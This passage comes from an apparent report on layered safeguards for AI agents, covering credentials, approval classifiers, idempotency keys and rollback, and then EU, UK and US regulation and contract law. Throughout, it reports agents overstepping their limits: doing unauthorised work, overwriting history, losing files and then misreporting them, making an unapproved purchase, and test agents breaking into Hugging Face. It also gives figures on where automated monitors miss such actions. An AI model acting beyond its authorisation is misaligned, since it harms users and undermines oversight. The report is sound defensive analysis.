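Instructions are still worth writing. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested Claude Code on harmless tasks with and without a statement of what the user had authorised. The agent did more than the user had authorised in 17.1% of runs without the statement and in none with it. Enforcement, by contrast, means that a separate program can refuse the agent's call. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026), such a program blocked all 11 forbidden requests that coding agents sent to a simulated service, though the study had too few runs to show how much a written rules file achieves.

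### Limits that software sets in advance

The first layer is a credential that permits only the approved action. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) describes an agent that should change the shipping address on account 123. A typo in the support ticket leads the agent to change account 132 instead, and the customer database reports success because the agent's login covers every account. A narrower credential would allow one address change on account 123 and expire after use, so the request for account 132 would fail. This works only if the credential is based on what the customer approved, since one based on the ticket would repeat the typo.

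*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and Pekker, 2026) proposes a rule for combining permissions. The owner of the data sets the maximum access, and the settings for a particular agent can only reduce it. A team that configures its agent carelessly therefore can't give it more access than the owner allowed.

Parameter validation comes next. Beyond the format that a schema requires, the shop's own code can check that the order belongs to the customer in the conversation and that the refund doesn't exceed the price. These checks would stop a $400 refund on a $40 order, but not a $40 refund on the wrong one of two $40 orders by the same customer.

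Policy rules outside the model cover conditions that depend on more than one value. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into such rules, and it distinguishes prohibitions from preconditions. If the shop doesn't refund orders older than 90 days, a prohibition blocks a refund when the records show that the order is older than that, while a precondition blocks it unless the records show that the order is 90 days old or less. The results differ only when the order date is missing, in which case the prohibition allows the refund and the precondition blocks it. *NOMOS* therefore prefers preconditions for confirmations and authorisations. Its rules take facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so an agent can't satisfy a rule by asserting that the customer has agreed.

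Spending and volume caps limit the damage from errors that pass every other rule. The shop's daily cap of $10,000 would stop a faulty update after 50 wrong refunds of $200, instead of after 5,000. The cap doesn't lower the error rate, and on a busy day it will also hold up correct refunds. Where the payment system supports spending mandates, customers can use one to cap an agent's purchases.

A cap can also apply to refusals, because repeated refusals are an easily detected sign that the agent has misunderstood its task. Claude Code has an automatic approval mode in which a second model, called a classifier, decides whether each risky command may run. After three refusals in a row or 20 in one session, the software goes back to asking the user, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

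### Previews and human approval

A preview shows a person what an action will do before it takes effect. Many approval prompts show only the command, and a short command can run a long program that the reviewer hasn't read. Zhong and colleagues counted uninformative prompts as a cause in 31 of their 290 reports. Their file system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a separate area and lists which files it added, changed or deleted. The user then accepts or discards the changes, and the agent can't accept them.

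*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of permission decisions, suggests that prompts should also show whether an action can be undone. A reviewer could then spend more time on a permanent deletion than on a change that the shop can reverse in a minute.

Another option is for the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists this among the designs already in use. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to disagree with. Approving a plan doesn't prevent the agent from later using a wrong order number, unless software compares each call with the plan.

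The 97% approval rate for individual requests doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if only 1% were dangerous. To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%). They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

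The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and they weren't working on their own projects. An engineer whose own database is at stake may well check more carefully. Still, the testers fell far short of the perfect reviewers assumed in the shop's table of requirements. If an agent gets 1% of its refunds wrong and a worker catches 13.6% of the errors, 0.86% of refunds go out wrong, about twice the shop's 0.4% limit for refunds between $50 and $500.

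Developers' own accounts also suggest that approval is often superficial. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of careful code reviewers. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after adjusting for how much they used agents. The sample wasn't representative, but the results give little support to the idea that warning people about the risks will make them read the prompts.

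Developers who inspected the exact changes to their code less often approved some sensitive actions, including destructive commands and changes to production settings, without close review. That fits the case for previews, although cautious people may both inspect code changes and review sensitive actions closely.

### What automated approval misses

In Anthropic's test, the classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic sells Claude Code and was explaining why it had made automatic approval the default, so it had an interest in the result. Its data from real use also favor automatic approval. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This evidence is weaker because users mostly chose the mode themselves, so the two groups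 may have differed in other ways.

The classifier did worse on real mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that it let through 17% of 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The classifier also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

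*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in three products. The test tasks left the limits of the user's permission unclear, for example by asking the agent to delete old files without saying whose. The automated checkers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in OpenAI's Codex. They also blocked 10% to 37% of in-scope actions. The samples were small (24 out-of-scope actions for Claude Code) and the benchmark's tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so these aren't error rates for ordinary work.

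The cause was mostly missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had looked up. When Yang and colleagues added the rule to the request, the checkers missed between 8% and 26% of those actions and blocked fewer correct ones. Stronger models gave no such improvement. When the agents repeated the tasks with the rules stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

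A checker also needs to see the records that an action affects. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, which doesn't show who owns the job. Checkers that were given the rules but saw only the commands missed 60% of wrong cancellations, compared with 4% when they also saw the results of the agent's earlier searches.

Even a checker that detects missing permission may approve the action. In one run, Codex's checker rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk and approved 16 of them, usually because the effect seemed small or reversible. A deployer that wants to strictly require permission has to build that requirement into the final decision, so that a low risk rating can't override it.

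### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose 1% of the deletions an agent proposes are wrong, and a check misses 5% of wrong deletions. If the check's misses are unrelated to the causes of the agent's errors, 1% × 5% = 0.05% of proposed deletions, or 1 in 2,000, are wrong and still go through. That is well within the shop's limit of 0.25% for deleting one customer's records.

But the agent and the check may share a blind spot. If a ticket contains the wrong customer number, a checker that reads the same ticket won't catch the error. If the 5% miss rate comes from a test with planted errors and Ghanem's measure of shared blind spots, ρ, is 4, the check misses 20% of the agent's own errors, and 0.2% of deletions go through wrongly. If ρ is above 5, the shop exceeds its limit. In the worst case, the check misses every error the agent makes, and 1% of deletions go through wrongly.

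Adding another check raises the same problem. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false statement, and it works equally well for two checks that let the same error pass. If they miss shares *a* and *b* of errors, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, both miss an error with probability

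*ab* + *r* × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*))

Two independent checks that miss 10% and 5% of errors together let through 0.5%. If the correlation *r* between their misses is 0.25, they let through 2.1%. The most they can let through is 5%, which happens when the weaker check misses everything the better one misses and so adds nothing. If an agent gets 1% of deletions wrong, independent checks would let through 1 wrong deletion per 20,000 deletions, and checks with a correlation of 0.25 would let through about 1 per 4,700.

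That correlation is realistic for language models. Gorbett and colleagues found an average of 0.25 when pairs of open-weight models gave written verdicts on the same statements. They also tested whether models from different families make better pairs, using internal activity instead of written answers. By one method the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. By another method it rose slightly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, so two of the best models may provide a less independent check than they seem to.

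In Anthropic's test with paid testers, a classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers stopped only six of those 116, or 5%, compared with 13.6% of all the dangerous commands, so the ones the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to recognise too. Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

### A lost reply and a double charge

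Checks on a proposed action can't prevent an error that arises while it runs. Suppose the shop's agent charges a customer $80:

1. The agent's software sends the charge to the payment company, which takes $80 from the customer's card.
2. The connection breaks before the confirmation arrives, so the software reports a timeout.
3. The agent takes the timeout for a failure and sends the charge again.
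4. The payment company sees a new request and takes another $80. The customer has paid $160.

Every call was valid, and a person would probably have approved each one. An idempotency key prevents the second charge. It is an identifier that the software creates once for this charge and attaches to every attempt. *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* (Leach), a post on the payment company Stripe's engineering blog, explains what the key does in each kind of failure. If the first request never arrived, the server has no record of the key and makes the charge. If the server stopped halfway, it resumes where it stopped. If only the reply was lost, it sends the saved result again, and the customer pays $80.

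According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the first version of its API rejects a repeated key if the details of the request have changed, which would catch an agent that retries with $800. But Stripe can delete keys after 24 hours, and it treats a request that reuses a deleted key as new, so an agent that resumes a job after a weekend could charge the customer again.

The other remedy is to check whether the first attempt succeeded before retrying. After the timeout, the software looks up the customer's recent charges with the payment company, finds the $80 charge and stops. This needs no key, but it fails if the first charge hasn't reached the payment company or isn't visible yet.

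Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested the two remedies together in August 2026. They built a wrapper, a layer of software around each tool, that attaches a key to every action. After an unclear failure, the wrapper checks whether the intended result exists and retries only if it doesn't. They had a small Google model perform two simulated tasks: activating a customer's account with exactly one welcome message, and recording an invoice. They did 300 runs, half with the wrapper and half without, at three levels of injected faults. At the highest level, 35% of calls timed out after the request had gone out.

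At that level, the share of runs with a duplicated action fell from 72% to 20% for the account task and from 76% to 20% for the invoice task. The agent completed the account task in every run with the wrapper, compared with 64% without it. The paper describes the reduction in duplicates as significant in all six combinations of task and fault level, but two of them narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold by its own figures. The comparison also favors the wrapper, because the researchers told the other agent to retry without checking and to leave out keys.

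A separate set of runs suggests that most of the benefit came from checking. The agent that retried blindly duplicated actions in 42% of runs, compared with about 28% for an agent that checked and then retried if necessary, and about 20% for one that checked but never retried.

In Li's larger experiment, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% across the faults tested when every tool that needed a key accepted one and nothing else changed. Agents reused the original key in 432 retries of slow requests and caused no duplicates. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or made up a new one for the retry. It is therefore safer to have ordinary code create and store the key than to leave this to the model.

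Some safeguards made duplicate actions more common. Software that automatically retried failed calls cut the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%, because it repeated the action before the model received any sign of a problem. In another case, a wrapper sent the model a notice that it would check before any retry. The model then asked a person for help less often, and its rate of duplicates after slow requests rose from 50% to 71%, since the check couldn't detect a request still on its way.

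### Delays, backups and logs

Soft deletion hides a record from normal use but keeps it until a later date. This helps only if somebody notices the mistake before then. Zhong and colleagues found that users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the reports where the timing was known, which suggests that even a short delay would often be enough. But people are more likely to report damage they can see, so less visible errors, such as one missing customer record, probably take longer to notice.

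A separate backup allows data to be recovered even when a deletion takes effect immediately, as it did at PocketOS. Vanlightly's *Remediation* recommends read-only copies, which an agent can't alter. Staff should also practise restoring from them. Of the reports with known outcomes that Zhong and colleagues collected, 40% involved at least some permanent loss.

After a customer reports one wrong refund, staff can use logs to find the other 4,999, although logs don't prevent the errors themselves. AAIF recommends recording the information the agent received, the action it requested, the rule that allowed it and the result. Kaffes would also record who relied on the change next. If the software writes to the log before each change, it can also save the old value, which makes the change easier to reverse. Wu and colleagues found that only 20% of the developers they surveyed logged or audited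 their agents' actions, although 53% restricted the agents' access.

### Undo, compensation and transactions

Undo restores an earlier state, for example by putting back the old version of a file. A compensating action leaves the original in place and offsets it, as a refund offsets a charge. A transaction groups several steps so that either all of them take effect or none do.

Within one system, a transaction can keep the agent's changes separate until the whole job is ready. *Cordon* (2026) describes software that does this for agents and discards a failed job's changes in a median of about 4 milliseconds. YoloFS also keeps changes separate, and it saves the state of the files after each command so that an agent can inspect what happened and go back. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the changes looked reasonable to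 the agent, but they were still kept separate, so the user could reject them.

A job that involves several companies can't usually run as one transaction, because no single system controls all the steps. The standard alternative is a saga, which *POLAR* (2026) traces to a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains that a saga divides the job into small transactions, each with a compensating action. If the shop's agent reserves an item, charges the card and then fails to book a courier, the software undoes the completed steps in reverse order, refunding the card and then releasing the item.

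Compensation can go wrong. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that other agents may have acted on the change in the meantime. If another customer's order has already used the released stock, reversing the release would create a new error.

An agent that causes damage may also be the wrong one to repair it. Vanlightly describes a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent proceeded as if it had worked and lost the files one by one. When the user asked it to reverse the move, it looked for them in a folder that had never existed.

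No undo or compensation can make a recipient forget an email or a leaked password. A refund reverses a double charge but not the overdraft fee the charge caused. For such effects, the shop has to rely on the layers that act before an action runs. Research has given recovery little attention. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed offered any way to roll back changes.

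### Who can install each layer, and what it costs

| Layer | Who can install it | Cost in speed and usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow credentials | The tool provider offers them, the deployer chooses them | Setup time; the agent stops when a task needs more access |
| Parameter validation | Tool provider or application provider | Almost no delay; blocks unusual but correct requests |
| Policy rules outside the model | The deployer writes them, the application provider or tool provider runs them | Almost no delay; staff must keep the rules up to date |
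| Spending and volume caps | Deployer, tool provider or payment company | Correct actions wait on busy days |
| Previews | Application provider | Reading time; needs a system that can hold changes back |
| Human approval | The application provider builds it, the deployer or user sets when it applies | The agent waits; attention falls with repetition |
| Automated approval | Application provider | Some computing cost and delay; blocks some correct actions |
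| Idempotency keys | The tool provider must accept them, the application provider attaches them | Almost none |
| Delayed or soft deletion | Tool provider, or the deployer for its own database | Storage; data that should go at once stays longer |
| Separate backups | Deployer or hosting company | Storage, and staff time for practice |
| Logs | Every party, for its own systems | Storage; the logs need protection if they hold personal data |

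Human approval takes the most time of any layer on long tasks. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, despite its testers' poor results. The advice is reasonable if the reviewer sees only a few such requests a week and each comes with a clear account of what it will change.

A deployer can add backups and logs without anyone's help, but it depends on the tool provider for narrow credentials and idempotency keys. If a tool lacks a safeguard, the deployer can sometimes put its own program between the agent and the tool. For example, if a hosting company deletes records immediately, the program can hide a record when the agent asks to delete it, then send the deletion request 30 days later. The program must hold the only login that can delete anything, because otherwise the agent could bypass it and call the hosting company directly.

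## What do regulators and standards bodies require?

The law requires few of these controls. None of the public rules and guidance below sets a maximum error rate for an agent's actions. The EU AI Act comes closest by requiring accuracy from "high-risk" systems, but most refund and coding agents fall outside that class.

### What the EU AI Act demands of high-risk systems

The AI Act applies to companies that sell AI systems in the EU or use them there. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, maintain it throughout its life, and withstand errors and faults as far as possible, for example with backups. The provider, usually the company that builds the agent product, must state the accuracy level in the instructions. Article 9 also requires the provider to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance.

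The provider picks the threshold. It could declare that its agent gets 97% of actions right, and a regulator who disagreed would have to argue that 97% is not appropriate for the intended purpose. Article 15 also doesn't require separate figures for deletions and lookups, so a declared average could hide the most damaging errors.

Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be made aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The Act requires that they can oversee the system "effectively", which arguably rules out approving actions without reading them. But it sets no minimum share of errors they must catch, so it is hard to say whether reviewers like Anthropic's testers, who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, would be good enough.

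Deployers have lighter duties than providers. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

### Is a refund or coding agent high-risk?

An AI agent is not ordinarily high-risk under the EU AI Act. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers areas including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Refunding orders and writing code are not on the list.

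This is because the Act's high-risk class is for systems that threaten health, safety or fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). An agent that deletes a car rental company's bookings mostly causes financial loss, however large.

Under the draft guidelines, an agent marketed as broadly applicable is high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses, because its intended purpose otherwise includes them. Excluding hiring in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the agent screening job applicants. A deployer can also take on a provider's obligations by changing the system's intended purpose. If the shop bought an agent to handle refunds and then set it to rank applicants for a warehouse job, the shop could have to meet those obligations.

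So high-risk status depends on the agent's purpose, not on its measured error rate or its access to a production database. A narrow agent therefore falls outside the accuracy rules even if it has the power to delete everything.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

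### When the EU duties apply

Most high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III
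- 2 August 2028 for products and their safety components

High-risk systems on the market before a cutoff date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Application providers often replace the model inside an agent, so some will need to know whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

In the meantime, one duty applies to the provider of a shop's agent. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure that systems which deal directly with people tell them they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. The disclosure may help a customer decide whether to double-check a refund, but it doesn't make the refund more likely to be right.

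### Singapore and the United Kingdom

Singapore's IMDA published guidance specifically for agents, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, in January 2026. It is voluntary and addresses organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Unlike the EU's high-risk rules, it covers both the shop's refund agent and a programmer's coding agent.

Under the framework, an organisation should limit an agent's tools and access before use, name the people responsible for it, test and monitor it, and tell users what it can do. The organisation should also require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. These processes are sensible and match the layers of control that engineers recommend. Deployers still have to choose their own acceptable error rate, and ignoring the framework is not in itself illegal.

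In March 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in Britain, published a paper on agentic AI and consumers. The paper creates no new duties, but existing consumer law applies to any business that deals with consumers, whether through staff or software. If a shop's AI agent wrongly tells customers that they have no right to a refund, the shop may have misled them. The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without first going to court.

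That power applies to errors that reach consumers, so it gives British shops a reason to test their agents. It would have done little for PocketOS, whose loss arose in dealings between businesses.

### Does the United States have any federal guidance on agents?

Nair (2026), in *The FTC Has Policed 13 AI Cases. None Target Agent Behavior*, reports that a July 2026 brief from the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, confirmed that no federal guidance specifically addresses agentic AI. The brief, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026, IF13151), is weak support for that claim because it covers military use and hacking. In its February version, the statement about missing guidance is a quotation from a Defense Department information centre, not the Service's own finding.

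The statement was also out of date by July. On 1 May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, had released *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* with the National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. Mayer Brown's *Multi-Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes it as 30 pages on the security risks of agents and how organisations can respond to them. Companies are not required to follow the guidance.

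### The AI AGENT Act

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a discussion draft of a bill released in June by US Senator Mark Warner (2026), would go further for one kind of agent. It would let people appoint an agent to shop, post and manage accounts for them on large online platforms, defined as those that have had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year.

The draft would require such an agent to:

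- follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations
- avoid reasonably foreseeable harm to the user
- act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person
- keep real-time records of its actions, which the user can ask to see

No contract could waive these duties. Companies offering agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which could revoke their registration for violations. The FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine.

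Fowler never approved Operator's egg purchase, so it would probably have breached the duty to follow directions, if the grocery service was large enough to be covered. The bill would not cover the shop's refund agent because that agent acts for the shop, not the customer.

The standard of an ordinarily prudent person is familiar for judging people but hard to apply to software. Even a prudent shop worker occasionally refunds the wrong order, so one mistake doesn't prove carelessness. To judge an agent by the same standard, the FTC would have to decide how many mistakes a prudent person makes. The draft partly avoids this problem by attributing an agent's violations to the company behind it when they form "a pattern or practice". A single wrong purchase might therefore not count, even if it was very expensive. Separately, the company must take reasonable measures to make its agents comply.

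According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), Warner introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051, and it is pending in the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill keeps the duty of care but does not settle who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorisation.

### The FTC chairman's position

The FTC already has power over unfair and deceptive business practices, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wants to use it. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he argued that agents are tools and that companies are responsible for what they do with them. When a tool does what someone told it to do, he said, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan calls this the administration's clearest message yet on liability for autonomous agents.

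The remarks are an enforcement position, not a rule. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that no statute, regulation or court decision supports them. California, by contrast, has a statute that stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy.

The comparison with a tool fits some cases better than others. Ferguson said that when AI companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the audit trails later showed it doing what it had been told. But at PocketOS, nobody told the agent to delete anything. Brinsa argues that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access people had given it. This is a better argument for holding companies responsible, because it also covers mistakes. It doesn't settle which company is responsible, because Crane created the token, Railway gave it full powers and Cursor's agent used it.

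Ferguson's record suggests that he would not always blame the model developer. In 2024, as a commissioner, he opposed an FTC case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. He argued that a company that supplies a tool with lawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use it to break the law. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. In April 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that he had told lawmakers the agency should not oversee AI as a whole.

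The FTC has since opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation group METR. Zweifel-Keegan writes that it reportedly concerns safety controls on agents, consumer data and cases where agents acted outside their test environments. The investigation followed a July incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It may show how far the FTC's powers reach, but a break-in by test agents is very different from an agent issuing a wrong refund.

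For ordinary errors, the FTC's power over deceptive claims may matter more. Nair counts at least 13 FTC cases on AI since September 2024, all about marketing. If an application provider advertises without evidence that its agent gets 99.9% of refunds right, the FTC can act on the claim even if no law covers agents specifically. This gives companies a poor incentive to avoid the risk by not publishing error rates.

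### What Princeton told NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes voluntary standards. In early 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation started an initiative on standards for agents and asked the public for comments on agent security. It also drafted *NIST AI 800-2*, a set of practices for testing language models on benchmarks.

Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and two colleagues replied to both. NIST's question about security covered attacks, hidden backdoors and harm from models that nobody has tampered with. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) concentrates on harm from untampered models. It gives the example of an airline's AI agent that approves a refund in three of five identical attempts and refuses it in the other two, so the airline is not enforcing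 its own policy even though no attacker is involved.

They recommend testing agents with the methods of their own study, including repeated runs, reworded requests and injected faults. Deployers would repeat the tests at regular intervals and set minimum scores for each use, with higher ones for a customer service agent that handles money than for an internal research assistant.

In their view, NIST should, among other things, issue guidance that ties the required reliability to the setting, as SIL bands tie it to the consequences of a failure. This would be the closest thing to a public error limit for agents. Even if voluntary, it would give buyers a reliability figure to put in a contract.

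The second submission, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), criticizes the draft by citing an earlier NIST framework, which treats reliability as a foundation of trustworthy AI and defines it as performing "as required, without failure", for a given time and under given conditions. The new draft mainly measures what models can do. It treats the number of runs per task as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, whereas the Princeton group wants repeated runs to be a basic requirement. The group also asks testers to report the worst outcomes as well as the average, and to release transcripts, since wrong charges and refunds may not show up in an accuracy score.

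If regulators ever rely on test scores, they should heed the researchers' warning about faulty tests. When an agent confidently solves a task but the answer key is wrong, the test marks the agent as both mistaken and overconfident. After the researchers removed tasks with known grading errors, predictability scores improved for almost every agent.

The proposed protocol is good at exposing erratic agents but much too small to certify reliable ones. Even if all the runs were independent, five error-free runs on each of 100 tasks would show only that the error rate is below about 0.6% per run, while the group would allow at most 0.1% for autonomous work in critical fields. NIST would need to specify the number of different tasks as well as the number of repeats.

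### The public instruments compared

| Instrument | Does it bind? | Who must comply | Agents covered | Error rate or process |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers and deployers | Those with a listed purpose or a safety role in certain products | Process; the provider sets and declares its own accuracy level |
| Singapore's framework | No | Nobody; written for deployers | All | Process |
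| UK consumer law, with the CMA's paper | The law does, the paper doesn't | Businesses dealing with consumers | Any that affect consumers | Neither; the law judges how the business treats consumers |
| CISA's joint guidance | No | Nobody; written for organisations adopting agents | All | Process, for security |
| AI AGENT Act | Not unless Congress passes it | Companies offering agents, and large platforms | Those acting for users on large platforms | A duty of care, records and registration |
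| FTC's existing powers | Yes | Most businesses | Any involved in an unfair or deceptive practice | Neither; the FTC decides case by case |
| NIST's draft on benchmark testing | No | Nobody; written for testers | Language models and systems built on them | Process, for testing |

### Private certification

A buyer who wants outside assurance today has to look to private certificates. AIUC-1, a standard for agents, comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that also offers insurance for them. It covers security, safety, privacy, accountability, harm to society and reliability. The reliability part deals with false statements and unsafe tool calls, and calls for outside testing of both. AIUC-1 is much closer to the shop's problem than ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard under which auditors certify how an organisation manages its AI. A company could assign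 every responsibility, document every risk and earn the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while selling an agent that gets 5% of refunds wrong.

The company that wants the certificate normally pays for the audit and the tests. An auditor who fails too many clients may lose business to a more lenient auditor, a familiar problem in credit ratings. An insurer has some reason to be strict because it pays when a certified agent causes an insured loss, but it also earns more by signing up more customers.

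Under Warner's draft, a company certified by a body that the FTC recognises would be legally presumed to meet its duties unless somebody proved otherwise. The draft bars a certifier that gets most of its revenue from any single agent company or large platform. A certifier with ten equal clients would pass that test, even if all its income came from the companies it certifies.

A certificate is also only as informative as the tests behind it. For example, 300 refund tests without an error would fall well short of the 750 the shop needs for refunds between $50 and $500. The shop should ask how many trials the tester ran for each kind of action, how many failed, and whether the agent still uses the model the tester examined.

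## Is a business or a person bound by what its agent does?

Regulators impose few requirements on most agents, but contract law already determines whether a deal stands when an agent makes a mistake. Suppose the shop tells its buying agent to order 10 desk lamps from a wholesaler at $30 each, and the agent orders 100. The wholesaler's sales agent accepts a second later, before any person at either company has seen the order. The shop meant to spend $300 and now seems to owe $3,000.

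Under most of the rules below, the shop has to pay unless the wholesaler knew or should have known that the order was a mistake. Deciding what a company knew is hard when only its software handled the order.

### Why software is not an agent in the legal sense

In law, an agent is a person or company that a principal authorises to deal with others on its behalf, such as an employee who buys stock for a shop. The employee agrees to act for the shop and owes it duties, and the shop can sue if the employee breaks them. A program can't agree to anything, owns nothing and can't be sued. The lawyers in IMDA's working group agreed that AI agents are not legal persons, and discussed agency law only briefly before concentrating on contract and tort.

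The law connects the order to the shop more directly, by treating the program as a tool. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, describes automated systems as tools with no independent will, whose output belongs to the person behind them. Lawyers call this step attribution. It settles only whose act the order was, not whether the shop can cancel the contract or recover its loss from somebody else.

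Not everyone accepts that an AI agent is a mere tool. *Agentic commerce*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, quotes the legal scholar L.H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithmic agent don't show enough intent to support a contractual promise. If the shop had only typed "restock the lamps", it arguably never promised to buy 100. But the wholesaler sees only the order, and contract law mostly goes by what the other side could reasonably understand. Scholz's rule would also let the shop escape bad deals by giving careless instructions.

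### The US rule on electronic agents

The District of Columbia and every US state except New York have adopted the 1999 Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act confusingly calls a program that acts without human review an "electronic agent", though the drafters' official comments describe such a program as a machine and a tool of whoever uses it.

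Two such programs can form a contract without anyone reviewing what they do. The comments give the example of a computer that orders goods when stock falls to a set level, and they treat its order as the act of the person it buys for. On that basis, the order for 100 lamps counts as the shop's own act. The drafters assumed that software would stay within its preset programming, but they foresaw that programs might one day devise their own instructions and left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly.

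UETA has a rule for mistakes, which West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error* sets out as that state enacted it. It covers three situations:

- The two sides agreed on a procedure for catching errors, and only one followed it. That side can cancel a wrong order if the other would have caught the error by following the procedure too.
- An individual made an error while dealing with somebody else's program, and the program gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual can cancel, but must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions about returning the goods, and not have used them.
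- In all other cases, the ordinary law of mistake and the parties' contract apply.

The first rule would help the shop if both companies had agreed to compare every order with a purchase request in a shared file. If the shop filed a request for 10 lamps and the wholesaler's software skipped the comparison, the shop could cancel the order.

The second rule probably doesn't help. It protects individuals, so an incorporated shop can't use it. A private customer would also struggle to use it, because it covers a person who types 100 instead of 10 into a seller's website, and here the customer's own software made the error. The customer could reply that if the agent's acts count as the customer's, its errors should too, but that stretches a rule written for human mistakes. The argument would also fail if the seller's site had shown a confirmation page and the agent had clicked through it.

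That leaves the ordinary law of mistake. In the United States, a party can generally cancel a contract over its own serious mistake about a basic assumption if the other side had reason to know of the mistake, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. It cannot cancel if it bears the risk of the mistake, for instance because it went ahead knowing that its information was limited. The wholesaler could argue that a shop that lets an agent buy without any check has knowingly gone ahead with limited information.

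### The UNCITRAL Model Law

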